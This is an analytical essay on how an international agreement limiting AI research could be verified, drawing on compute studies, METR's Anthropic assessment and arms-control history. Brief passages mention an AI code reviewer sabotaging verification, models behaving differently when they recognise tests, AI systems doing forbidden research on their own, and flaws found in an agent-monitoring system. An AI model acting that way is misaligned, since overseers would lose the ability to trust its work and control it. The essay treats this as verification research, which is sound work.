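Much of the technical work on verification leaves out small experiments. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, for example, covers only projects that use thousands of chips for months, so that states can set rules for frontier development without intruding on smaller work. The limit is sensible for protecting privacy, but a lot of research falls below it.

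### How much computing power a new idea needs

Barnett, who works at MIRI, catalogued 36 innovations used in two openly released models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. All 36 innovations concern pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. For each one, Barnett went to the paper that introduced it and estimated the total number of operations in its experiments and the combined speed of the chips that ran them.

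An idea can need fast hardware but few operations to develop. ZeRO, a method for spreading training across many chips, took hardware about as fast as 50 H100s but a negligible number of operations. Some methods perform the same mathematics more efficiently, so their inventors only have to run them briefly to see that they work. A quarter of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations.

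About half the innovations needed less hardware than eight H100s. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would start monitoring clusters only above twice that size, or 16 H100s. A cap on operations at the level OpenAI used to train GPT-2, a 2019 language model, would also have allowed about half the innovations.

The table shows how long eight H100s would take to do various tasks, assuming they run at 40% of their top speed. The operation counts for the three innovations come from Barnett.

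| Task | Operations | Time on eight H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments behind byte-pair encoding, a way of splitting text into pieces | 9 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 47 minutes |
| Experiments behind the transformer | 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 3.5 hours |
| Experiments behind FlashAttention, a faster way to run transformers | 6 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 2 days |
| Largest training run the draft agreement would allow | 10<sup>24</sup> | 10 years |
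| A very large training run in 2025 | 10<sup>26</sup> | 1,000 years |

These figures probably understate what the researchers used, because papers rarely describe the failed experiments that came first. But they may overstate what the researchers needed, since people with plenty of chips have little reason to use them sparingly. The study also leaves out the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and everything developers do to a model after pretraining.

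A more serious problem is that the study counts every innovation equally. Gundlach and colleagues' 2025 study, which Scher cites, found that the benefits of several major innovations depend on scale. If the innovations that need large experiments are also the most valuable, the half that need only small ones could account for much less than half of the progress. Suppose that 18 innovations needing only small experiments each made training 5% more efficient, and 18 needing large experiments each made it 20% more efficient. Together, the first group would make training 2.4 times as efficient, and the second almost 27 times.

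Scale also matters for choosing between ideas. People in the industry report that many methods do well in small experiments but disappoint in large ones. A team with eight chips could therefore come up with promising methods but would struggle to tell which would improve a frontier model. To find out, the team would need more chips, which would make it easier to detect.

Experiments have also been getting bigger. Among innovations that used a non-negligible number of operations, that number grew about 2.5-fold a year. Across all the innovations, hardware capacity roughly doubled each year. If these trends continued, the median innovation in 2028 would use about 1,000 H100s. But the growth may partly reflect how many chips researchers had, and they would probably learn to use fewer under a cap.

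Barnett concludes that caps on computing power alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that US export controls are unlikely to slow it much in rival countries. The evidence supports these conclusions well for individual ideas, but less well for progress at the frontier, where someone has to show that the ideas work at scale.

### Watching the chips

Chip-use verification means checking what kind of work AI chips are doing, ideally without revealing its content. It starts with chips their owner has declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes three ways to collect evidence: security features inside the chips can log their activity, devices on the network can intercept data passing between chips, and sensors can measure physical signs such as power use.

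Monitors then compare this evidence with the owner's account. They can rerun a sample of the declared work on computers they trust to see whether they get the same result. They can also add up the declared work and check whether it accounts for everything the chips did.

This kind of accounting detects large training runs much better than research. Suppose a data centre has 1,000 chips, which provide 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month. If monitors can account for those hours to within 2%, the margin of error is 14,400 chip-hours. An eight-chip experiment that ran all month would use 5,760, well inside the margin, while a training run on half the chips would be impossible to miss.

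Monitors would therefore need to check what kind of work is being done as well as how much. Scher discusses several ways to do this, which are at different stages of development.

| Check | What goes in | What comes out | State of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload classification | Power draw, memory activity, identity of the user | A likely type of work | Cloud companies have similar tools for detecting cryptocurrency mining; detecting research needs development |
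| Training review | All the code used to train a model | Any new method that matters for frontier AI | Needs a reliable way to match the code to what the chips ran |
| Automated code review | Code, experiment logs, research documents | Findings about compliance only | Commercial tools look for bugs and security flaws; monitors would have to adapt and secure them |
| Monitoring of model use | Users' requests, the model's answers, its use of other software | Possible research tasks | Companies already screen for misuse; proving full coverage to outsiders is very difficult |
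| Capability tests | Access to a model | Scores to compare with earlier ones | Testing exists; predicting normal progress does not |

Workload classification would be most useful under a simple rule, such as a ban on all new training, because software would only have to distinguish training from inference (running a finished model). But most plausible rules would depend on an experiment's purpose, and two experiments can draw the same power even if one improves a translation system and the other improves AI in general. Classification could help inspectors decide where to look, but it could seldom prove a violation.

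Training review is more promising because it applies when a covert project would want to use its results. A project with a small secret data centre might discover a better training method and then want a much larger cluster to exploit it. Under an agreement, the monitors would probably know about all the largest clusters. If owners had to submit their training code, an automated reviewer could check that every method in it was either already known or irrelevant to frontier AI. This would make secret discoveries less useful, although it wouldn't show whether anyone had made them.

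The reviewer would need a record of what was "already known", but companies keep many of their methods secret. Unless a company supplied a confidential list of its methods at the start of the agreement, it could present a new discovery as an old trade secret. Companies would probably be reluctant to supply such a list.

Monitors might also review the training data, since better data can improve a model as much as better code can. Scher notes that researchers have proposed ways to verify which data went into a model, but these aren't ready for use. A rule on data would also be hard to define. It might limit the amount of AI-written text, for instance, or the subjects the data covers.

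Research on better AI chips is easier to monitor than research on algorithms, because a chip design has to pass through a few companies before it becomes a product. Designers depend on specialised software from firms such as Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, and only a few manufacturers, including TSMC in Taiwan and SMIC in China, can make the most advanced chips. Inspectors could work with these companies or take finished chips apart to see whether performance had improved. They would be less likely to notice a design that existed only on paper.

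### Reading code and model use

Automated code review would monitor research inside declared organisations. An AI system would read a laboratory's code, experiment logs and research documents and report only what inspectors needed to know, for instance that one project contained a new training algorithm. The inspectors wouldn't see the algorithm itself unless they had grounds to investigate further.

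They would have to be sure that the system reviews all the code the laboratory actually uses, every time it should. They would also have to be sure that the system is competent, that nobody has manipulated it, and that it isn't sabotaging the verification itself, as an AI reviewer might try to do.

A signed ledger could help with the first problem. The laboratory would regularly record a digital fingerprint of its code, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the code. Inspectors could later ask for the code from a particular day and recompute its fingerprint. A match would show that the laboratory had not changed that code since then, though it couldn't show that the laboratory had recorded all of its code.

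Monitoring model use is meant to catch people who ask an AI system to do restricted research, and AI systems that do it on their own. Software would read the requests and answers and flag any that looked like work on better training methods. AI companies already do this for other forbidden uses, and Scher expects adding AI research to be fairly easy. But users can disguise what they are asking for, and a model can run on relatively few chips. For high confidence, the monitoring would have to cover virtually every cluster that could run a capable model.

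### Testing models for unexplained gains

Testers can also detect research by its results. If an agreement froze both training and algorithms, a laboratory's models should stop improving. A clear rise in their test scores would mean that somebody was still making progress, even if testers could not tell how.

The test would be most useful where monitors had little access to a company's work, because they would only need access to its models. However, it would miss any model they didn't know existed. It is also hard to decide how much improvement needs an explanation, because researchers cannot predict well how a given change in computing power, data or methods will affect a model's abilities. An innocent change might produce a surprising gain. Models are also getting better at recognising tests and may behave differently in them. Scher therefore treats a jump in scores as a reason to investigate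 rather than as proof.

### METR's measurements at Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR, an American non-profit that evaluates frontier models, used a version of this method to measure the pace of research at Anthropic. Anthropic provided benchmark scores, including those of unreleased models, and data on training compute, staff numbers and its use of AI. METR also held about 15 interviews, with a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models.

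METR asked whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of any acceleration came from AI. Its main analysis used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. After October 2025 the score rose about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

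METR also drew on evidence it could not publish. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though about 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI's help with the research.

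A monitor who had read only Anthropic's public risk report would have had a less accurate picture than one who had also seen the private data. The public report, published in August, put the acceleration from AI at "not yet" a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible, Brinsa reports, and METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July.

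Employees' impressions were much less useful. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, since a researcher who sets up experiments faster may still have to wait for the results, and many experiments fail. In a review of an earlier risk report, METR (2026) had found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

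METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which could redact any non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress, which a monitor of research would particularly want to see. Midway through the study, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. An agreement that restricted capabilities research but allowed safety research would depend on such a check.

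METR's work shows that outsiders with good access can roughly measure how fast a willing company is progressing. Inspectors under an agreement could not assume that a company was willing, but a complete halt would make their task easier in one respect, because they would only have to detect whether a laboratory was improving at all, whereas METR had to distinguish fast progress from faster progress. Even with margins of error as wide as METR's, inspectors would notice a laboratory that kept improving at its old speed, but probably not one improving at 5% of that speed.

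### When AI systems do the research

Most AI research has so far needed both chips and skilled people. Scher argues that once AI systems can do the research themselves, a covert project will need only the chips. According to METR, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely on its own, but Anthropic's researchers described early signs that it soon might.

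AI systems that can do research would undermine any attempt to monitor research by following researchers. Suppose a few chips can run 50 copies of a system, each doing the work of one researcher. The copies could work all 168 hours of the week, which would equal the hours of 210 people with 40-hour weeks. They would have no visas, salaries or employment histories to track. They would still need chips for their experiments, so monitoring computing power would become even more important.

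Automated research also has an advantage for monitors. Recording everything an AI system writes raises fewer legal and moral objections than recording everything a person writes, and monitors can watch a system on a declared chip all the time. Companies already monitor the AI agents that work for them, though imperfectly. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and found vulnerabilities, according to Bot Mutiny. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its live systems, but METR had not verified this.

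An agreement could also restrict which models exist. Scher gives the example of a rule that would cap computer code at 5% of a model's training data and require the finished model to score below a certain level on tests of AI research. But evaluators can't yet establish the upper limit of a model's abilities, so a low score might only mean that they hadn't found the right way to use the model. METR's findings suggest that such a rule would also come late, since models that speed up research are already in use.

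Monitors could instead allow declared chips to run only approved models. They would need proof of which model each chip was running, which is difficult to get from today's proprietary hardware and software. The closest precedent is the technology meant to stop people copying films and music, which has a poor record. Copies of capable models could also reach unmonitored chips, because company security would probably not withstand a determined attack by a well-resourced state.

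### Undeclared data centres

These checks work only on chips, laboratories and models that the monitors know about. A data centre they don't know about could run experiments and AI systems that do research, and none of the checks would apply. Scher considers this the hardest problem in verifying limits on research.

One way to look for such sites is to count chips. The IAEA requires nuclear facilities to list all their nuclear material, then compares the lists with what its inspectors find to see whether any is missing. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, describes an equivalent for AI, in which data centres would list their chips and other hardware. Krawec rates its feasibility as low for now because no international body has the power to demand such lists.

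Even a nearly complete count of chips could miss enough of them to do research. If the world had 10 million H100 equivalents and monitors located 99.9% of them, the missing 10,000 could form 1,250 clusters of eight chips, or a single data centre big enough to have trained a frontier model in 2025. The count alone would not show whether the chips were in use, in storage or broken.

Larger hidden sites should be easier to find, but a site need not be very large to matter. A thousand H100s would draw about 1.25 megawatts, less than many ordinary factories use. Running at 40% of their top speed, they could take about a month to complete the largest training run that Scher and colleagues' draft allows. Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to train large models across several distant sites with little loss of efficiency. If so, monitors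 would have to find small data centres as well as large ones.

Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every eight-chip cluster in the world. But a larger project would need people to build, supply and run its site, and Scher expects informants and intelligence agencies to have the best chance of exposing it.

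## Informants, interviews and inspections

Arms inspectors have relied on human sources for decades, so Scher's confidence in informants and intelligence agencies can be tested against a long record. In most past cases, though, a tip could lead inspectors to physical evidence, such as enriched uranium or traces of nerve agent, while restricted AI research may leave only files and researchers' memories.

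### What an informant would need

A researcher who wanted to report a secret project would have to reach someone outside it without getting caught. Encrypted messages may not be enough, because an employer or government that controls the researcher's computer can read them before they are encrypted. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore proposes that laboratories regularly send their relevant staff to a nearby office that the inspectors have secured. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so that nobody watching could tell who had talked.

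Some staff might have evidence of a violation without realising it. During the visit, they could use a supervised computer to read their employer's declarations about their work. Neither the employer nor the inspectors could see the screen. An engineer whose project had used 5,000 chips might notice that the declaration listed only 500. The engineer could report the mismatch but could not hand over code or models.

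A laboratory might leave its most important people off the list of visitors, or send impostors. Inspectors could compare the list with publications and social media, and test whether visitors knew what someone in their job should know. But an undeclared project would send nobody. Its staff would need another way to report it, such as an anonymous website or a foreign embassy.

Rewards could persuade more people to come forward. Scher points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A similar scheme would be easy to apply to companies that broke a domestic law. But a government running a secret project would pay no penalty, so the other countries would have to fund the reward. They could discourage false reports by paying only after independent confirmation.

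Scher also suggests offering asylum to informants and their families. The reported limits on family travel would make this offer hard to use in China.

The chance that somebody talks depends heavily on how many people know. OpenAI named 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, Meta named 529 for Llama 3, and Google named 1,254 for Gemini, by the count in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. These lists probably leave out many builders, suppliers and maintenance staff. If each person who knows has the same independent chance *p* of reporting in a year, the chance of at least one report from *n* people over *t* years is

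1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*nt*</sup>

The table applies this to a two-year project, with invented values for *p*.

| Chance that one person reports in a year | 300 people know | 50 people know |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99.8% | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 45% | 10% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6% | 1% |

A competent violator would aim for the bottom right of the table by choosing loyal staff, watching them closely and telling few of them the truth. Using AI systems as researchers would also help the violator, because the project would need fewer people. Governments could require developers to train those systems to refuse forbidden work and report it. The violator could have someone remove that training, but that person would then be another potential informant.

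Current law in both countries discourages researchers from reporting to foreign inspectors. A 2025 California law protects some AI company employees who report catastrophic dangers, but an American who gave trade secrets to foreign inspectors could still face prosecution. China's counter-espionage law, which legislators broadened in 2023, covers documents and data related to national security. Both governments would have to exempt reports to inspectors, and researchers would have to trust the exemption. They might trust it when reporting a company that had defied the government, but those working on either government's own secret project would probably expect to go to prison for reporting it.

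### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 without any provision for inspections. The Soviet Union, a founding member, was secretly expanding its biological weapons programme at the time. *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* (Smithson, 2025) estimates that the programme eventually employed about 65,000 people at 40 to 50 sites. Much of the programme belonged to Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make civilian medicines.

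Western governments had some evidence of the programme. In 1979 anthrax killed dozens of people downwind of a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, and by the following March US intelligence had accounts from four Soviet sources. American analysts also studied Soviet scientific papers and concluded that the Soviet Union was trying to engineer more dangerous germs. In 1986 the Defense Intelligence Agency's *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* publicly accused Moscow of breaking the treaty. But Doug MacEachin, the CIA's arms control chief, said such estimates had little credibility because they often went beyond the evidence. Many Western officials also assumed that a country with nuclear weapons would not bother with biological ones.

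In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, walked into the British embassy in Paris and asked for asylum. He was the programme's first high-level defector, 14 years after the treaty came into force.

It took so long partly because few of the 65,000 knew what they were working on. *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program* (Zilinskas, 2006) describes a system of cover stories called "legends", which might present work on a dangerous virus as vaccine research. New recruits thought they were doing ordinary science. Those with more clearance were told the work was a defence against American weapons. Only a small group above them, about 30 of the 4,200 staff at one institute, knew it was offensive. Even Pasechnik learned only after defecting that the work violated a treaty, according to The Spectator (1993).

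An AI project could use legends too. Its managers could tell engineers that they were improving a translation system, or that inspectors had approved the work. Engineers would be easier to deceive about small experiments than about a finished model, because anyone who tested the model would see what it could do.

Pasechnik's evidence did not end the programme quickly. The British and American ambassadors protested privately in May 1990. Soviet officials drafted a reply for their foreign minister to give in August, which included "We have no biological weapons." *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) published the internal documents. Western experts made their first visits in January 1991. Soviet staff had removed evidence and memorised cover stories, but the visitors noticed chambers for testing explosive aerosols and far more safety equipment than the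 supposed work required. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in January 1992, more than two years after Pasechnik defected. Russia has never opened its main military biological laboratories to outsiders.

An informant also needs listeners who understand the subject. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, defected in 1992 and described germs that Soviet scientists had engineered to resist known medicines. Smithson reports that one American expert dismissed the account as "sheer fantasy". An intelligence officer might likewise dismiss an AI researcher's description of a strange new training method, or fail to see why the method mattered.

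The Soviet case supports Scher in one respect, because a defector convinced governments that were still unsure after seeing evidence from satellites and scientific papers. But a 14-year delay would make detection useless in AI, where a lead of a few months could matter. An AI informant might well come forward sooner, because many AI researchers can travel abroad and few Soviet weapons scientists could, although China's new travel controls weaken that advantage.

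Governments later negotiated a verification protocol for the biological weapons treaty, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It said the protocol would put "national security and confidential business information at risk" (quoted in Dando and Whitby, 2025). American AI companies would probably make the same objection, because their training methods are among their most valuable secrets.

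### Interviews in Iraq

After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. A UN commission, UNSCOM, ran most of the inspections until 1998. Its successor, UNMOVIC, worked in Iraq from November 2002 to March 2003, and the IAEA handled nuclear matters throughout. Inspectors could go anywhere at any time and question people. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* warns that later agreements are unlikely to copy these powers, which the Security Council imposed on a defeated country.

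Iraqi scientists had a strong reason to lie. In 1991 Rihab Taha, who led the biological weapons team, made colleagues sign a document saying they would be executed if they revealed the team's progress. Richard Spertzel, a former inspector, told USINFO (2002) about interviews full of inconsistencies and lies.

Inspectors could still learn from an unconvincing lie if they had evidence to check it against. In 1988 Iraq's health ministry bought about 40 tons of growth medium, a nutrient mixture for culturing bacteria, which was far more than its hospitals needed. Inspectors asked where it had gone, and Iraq could not give a credible answer. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents, so the inspectors had exposed the central lie before the most important defector, Hussein Kamel, left the next month. Kamel was Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and had overseen the programme. After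 he defected, Iraq also admitted putting the agents into weapons.

Inspectors could question members of a team separately about which experiments they had run in the past month and on which chips, then check their answers against the chips' activity logs. A team would find it difficult to invent a consistent account of a month's work. But the method depends on reliable records. If a researcher had tested an idea on eight undeclared chips, inspectors would have no logs to compare the answers with.

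Before the 2003 war, Iraq gave the IAEA a list of 430 important staff from its former nuclear programme. The IAEA interviewed 17 people. At first they refused to speak without an Iraqi observer, and later they asked for tape recordings. Only two agreed to a private, unrecorded conversation. The Congressional Research Service's *Iraq* says the Iraqi government had reportedly discouraged private interviews until mid-February. Yet an IAEA report quoted by Britain's Iraq Inquiry says most of the conversations significantly improved the agency's understanding of Iraq's nuclear abilities. Its inspectors correctly found no sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme.

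Scher suggests that a researcher's own country could oversee the interview to prevent misconduct by inspectors. But as Iraq showed, an observer who protects a scientist from foreign pressure can also report every answer to the government. Interviews abroad would be safer, though Chinese researchers would probably need official permission to attend. The IAEA had worked out how to hold some interviews abroad before the war stopped its work.

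If restricted research were a crime, American researchers could refuse to answer questions by invoking their constitutional right not to incriminate themselves. The government could offer them immunity in return for truthful answers, which would make sense if finding the research mattered more than punishing the people doing it.

Honest interviewees may also fail to prove that forbidden work has ended. Iraq destroyed many of its weapons in 1991 without witnesses or proper records, and then could not prove what it had destroyed. UNMOVIC writes that proving a negative is often "a mission impossible". An AI company could make the same mistake by deleting its restricted code on the day an agreement began. Sealing a copy and deleting the rest in front of inspectors would be better.

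### Declaring research to the IAEA

Iraq hid much of its early nuclear work at sites where it had declared no nuclear material, so the IAEA's routine inspections missed it. In response, the agency approved the Additional Protocol in 1997, a model agreement that states can add to their existing inspection agreements. Article 2 requires a state to describe and give the location of "nuclear fuel cycle-related research and development activities not involving nuclear material". This would cover a team testing a new uranium centrifuge without any uranium.

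The protocol is the closest precedent for declaring AI research, because it covers work that has not yet produced anything an inspector could measure. It exempts basic science, and its strictest reporting duty applies to research that the government funds, authorises, controls or commissions. A state only has to make "every reasonable effort" to report purely private research, and only for the most sensitive kinds, such as uranium enrichment.

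The IAEA checks a state's declaration against scientific papers, satellite images, trade data and the state's earlier statements. If something doesn't fit, it asks for an explanation and can request a visit, usually with 24 hours' notice. Inspectors may look around, examine certain records and wipe surfaces for microscopic uranium particles. They do not check every declaration routinely. A state that cannot admit them to some research sites may try to satisfy them by other means.

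South Korea's experience suggests that requiring declarations can expose hidden research. In August 2004, as it prepared its first declarations under the protocol, the government disclosed that scientists at a state laboratory had used lasers to enrich about 0.2 grams of uranium in 2000. It said they had acted without its knowledge. Older rules already required South Korea to report the experiments because they involved nuclear material, but it did so only when the broader declarations were due.

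An AI agreement could require the same lists of projects, sites and purposes, but wiping surfaces for samples would not reveal a new training algorithm. Inspectors would need to read code or question staff, which is more intrusive than looking around a laboratory. The agreement would also need stronger rules for private research, since companies do most frontier work. Exempting basic science would leave a serious gap, because a general idea in AI can become part of a commercial model within months.

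Neither the United States nor China has accepted the full protocol. Both are recognised nuclear-weapon states, and the protocol is mainly meant to stop other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. The American version lets the government exclude anything that affects national security, and China's mainly covers its dealings with countries that have no nuclear weapons. An AI agreement would therefore require both governments to declare the kind of sensitive research they have kept out of their nuclear declarations.

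### Challenge inspections that nobody has requested

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member state request a short-notice inspection, called a challenge inspection, of any site in another member state. The inspected state has no right to refuse. The treaty's executive council can stop a request it considers abusive, but only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. No state has requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997.

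The reasons are mostly political. A government that demands an inspection publicly accuses another state and may have to reveal some of its intelligence. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused state will claim vindication, and it can demand an inspection in return. Governments usually prefer to ask questions privately. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) adds that states do not demand inspections when a suspected violator has a powerful protector, as Syria had in Russia. The United States and China need no protector, because either could retaliate by itself.

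Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose triggering some inspections automatically when electricity use or chip activity changes without explanation, so that no government would have to make an accusation. This would probably work better than waiting for a challenge, though many triggers would be false alarms, as in any search for rare violations. It would also miss projects too small to show up in the data.

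Scher instead suggests search warrants from an international judge whose appointment the host country has accepted. A judge could examine secret evidence, so the accuser would not have to publish it. But the host might accept only judges who seemed unlikely to approve a search.

The chemical treaty's timetable would also need changing for AI. The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before a team reaches its border and can then take up to 108 hours to let the team inside the site, so five days can pass between notice and entry. Inspectors can watch vehicles leaving in the meantime, which makes sense for barrels of chemicals, but an AI laboratory could send its code elsewhere over the internet or erase it in minutes. The treaty also lets the inspected state log off computers to protect unrelated secrets.

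Short-notice visits would be better for finding hidden data centres than hidden research. A site with 10,000 chips might have 1,250 servers, which nobody could remove unnoticed in a few hours. To find hidden research, inspectors would need the right to copy and seal the site's data as soon as they arrived.

The U.S. law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention limits the treaty's supposedly absolute right of access. The president may refuse an inspection that threatens national security, and if a site's owner objects to a challenge inspection, officials need a criminal search warrant. An AI company could use a similar rule to delay an inspection while lawyers argued about whether there was enough evidence for a warrant.

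In China, inspectors would depend on the government for transport, escorts and access. Spertzel described Iraqi escorts arriving hours late and other vehicles splitting up the inspectors' convoys. Chinese officials could cause similar delays without formally refusing anything. An agreement could treat an unexplained delay as a violation, but the other government would still have to decide whether to end the agreement over it.

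Inspections can deter violations even when they find little. Kamel and other senior Iraqis told UNMOVIC and its predecessor that the inspections had discouraged Iraq from restarting forbidden work. Iraq resumed banned missile work between 1999 and 2002, when no inspectors were in the country. A right to inspect probably deters much less if nobody expects inspectors to use it.

### Auditors, signatures and records

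Inspectors can also stay at a site permanently. Under a 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, about 30 Americans lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, for 13 years and watched what left through its gate. Soviet inspectors did the same at a factory in Utah. This shows that rivals will accept each other's inspectors at sensitive sites on equal terms. But the inspectors at Votkinsk were looking for missiles, which are difficult to hide in a truck, and they did not need to understand the designs inside the factory.

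An auditor in an AI laboratory would have to read code, attend meetings and know what normal research looks like. Scher notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, so long-term technical oversight is possible. Hiring suitable people for AI would be expensive. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Auditors might also be lenient in the hope of a job at the companies they inspect, and some would later join them.

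*Article IX* would put auditors in selected high-risk organisations, including former AI companies and projects that resemble restricted research. The auditors would be most useful in companies that had promised to stop one kind of work while continuing another.

Signed attestations cost much less. Scher proposes that at least five employees from different divisions periodically certify that no restricted research is under way or planned. The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act similarly requires company executives to certify financial reports and punishes false statements. A signature is weak evidence that a claim is true, but asking for one can alert an honest employee to a problem. A manager who wants five false attestations also needs each signer either to lie or to be unaware of the research. In a secret state project, the government could promise not to prosecute anyone who signed falsely.

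Organisations could also be required to keep meeting notes, code changes and records of chip use, and to show them to inspectors on request. Companies would probably prefer this to resident auditors, but they could omit or fake records. Spertzel said Iraq swamped inspectors with false documents and dummy companies. AI systems can now write convincing paperwork quickly, so inspectors would need evidence that is harder to fake, such as a released product that the recorded work should have produced.

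Labels in the records can also mislead. In 1991 Iraq declared its work on the nerve agent VX as laboratory research, but it later admitted producing 3.9 metric tons, according to UNMOVIC's *Examples of lessons learned* (2005). An AI company could likewise describe the development of a frontier model as a series of small experiments.

### Intelligence and Scher's judgement

Intelligence agencies can look for violations without a rival's permission. They can intercept messages, recruit sources, and follow payments for chips or staff. US-Soviet and US-Russian nuclear treaties protected some of this work by forbidding each side to interfere with the other's national technical means, the satellites and other tools a country uses to monitor a rival without the rival's help. Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied a treaty database in which all ten clauses of this kind were in bilateral agreements,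 which makes them a natural model for the United States and China.

International inspectors often depend on national intelligence agencies. The IAEA has frequently learned of nuclear violations from them, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Satellites cannot pick out small AI experiments, so agencies would need to rely more on intercepted messages and human sources. They could also run sting operations, for instance by pretending to recruit researchers for a secret project. Police could do this at home to catch rogue scientists, but in a rival country it would be espionage, and the rival might reasonably suspect that the agents were trying to steal its technology.

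Intelligence agencies have missed real weapons programmes and reported imaginary ones. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Western agencies failed to identify Al Hakam, Iraq's main factory for biological agents, and it survived the bombing. Coalition aircraft destroyed an infant formula plant that had no part in the programme. In 2002 the United States stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had an active biological weapons programme, including mobile laboratories. The false claim about the laboratories came from one defector, code-named Curveball. Koblentz (2009) writes that every American allegation about Iraqi biological weapons activity before the 2003 invasion proved wrong.

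Scher's ranking is still reasonable for covert projects, largely because the alternatives (auditors, attestations and records) cannot reveal a site that inspectors don't know about. But past cases give little reason to expect informants and intelligence agencies to find such a site quickly, or to be right when they think they have. Inspectors uncovered Iraq's biological programme by combining methods, checking what people said against what the country had bought.

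That combination would be difficult to reproduce in AI. Suppose a Chinese engineer told American officials about a secret laboratory in Hangzhou that was improving training methods on 64 chips. Inspectors could visit the address, but if they found 64 chips and no code, they could not tell whether the engineer had lied or the laboratory had erased its work. Chinese officials would have the same doubt if an American engineer reported a similar laboratory in Texas. An informant who brought a dated copy of the code would be far more useful, but would have to take a much greater risk to get it.

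## How much monitoring rivals can accept

Technical work on verification often assumes that the governments are willing to cooperate. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, for instance, assumes "substantial political will". In practice, each government would have to decide whether cheating was worth the risk and how much of its own research to show a rival. Too little monitoring makes cheating worthwhile, but a government asked to accept too much may decide it is safer without an agreement.

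### When cheating pays

Harack and colleagues look for checks that would work on a state that follows the rules only as far as it could be caught breaking them. A simple model shows how likely detection must be to restrain such a state. Suppose cheating gains *g* if nobody detects it and costs *L* if somebody does, both compared with complying. If the chance of detection is *p*, the expected value of cheating is

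(1 − *p*)*g* − *pL*

The state has no reason to cheat if this is zero or less, which means

*p* ≥ *g* / (*g* + *L*)

If *g* is 3 and *L* is 1, the chance of detection must be at least 75%. If *g* is 1 and *L* is 3, 25% is enough. Governments can therefore deter cheating with fewer inspectors if they make the consequences worse.

The chance of detection also depends on how long the cheating takes. If monitors have a 5% chance of discovering a secret project each month, they have a 46% chance (1 − 0.95<sup>12</sup>) of catching a 12-month project but only a 26% chance of catching a 6-month one. Faster research therefore makes the same monitoring less effective. If covert projects sped up as much as METR found Anthropic had, a year's work would take about six months.

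| Length of secret project | Chance of detection at 5% a month | Monthly chance needed if *g* = 1, *L* = 3 | Monthly chance needed if *g* = 3, *L* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 46% | 2.4% | 11% |
| 6 months | 26% | 4.7% | 21% |
| 3 months | 14% | 9.1% | 37% |

In the model, a cheater who gets caught loses the whole gain. That assumption is reasonable for missiles, which inspectors can destroy, but researchers still know what they have learned. Suppose a state keeps half the gain after detection. When *g* is 1 and *L* is 3, the required chance of detection rises from 25% to 29%. When *g* is 3 and *L* is 1, the state comes out ahead even if it is certain to be caught, so no amount of monitoring will deter it.

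The model also leaves out false alarms. If a compliant state has a 10% chance of being penalized by mistake, complying is less attractive, and the 25% threshold rises to 32.5%.

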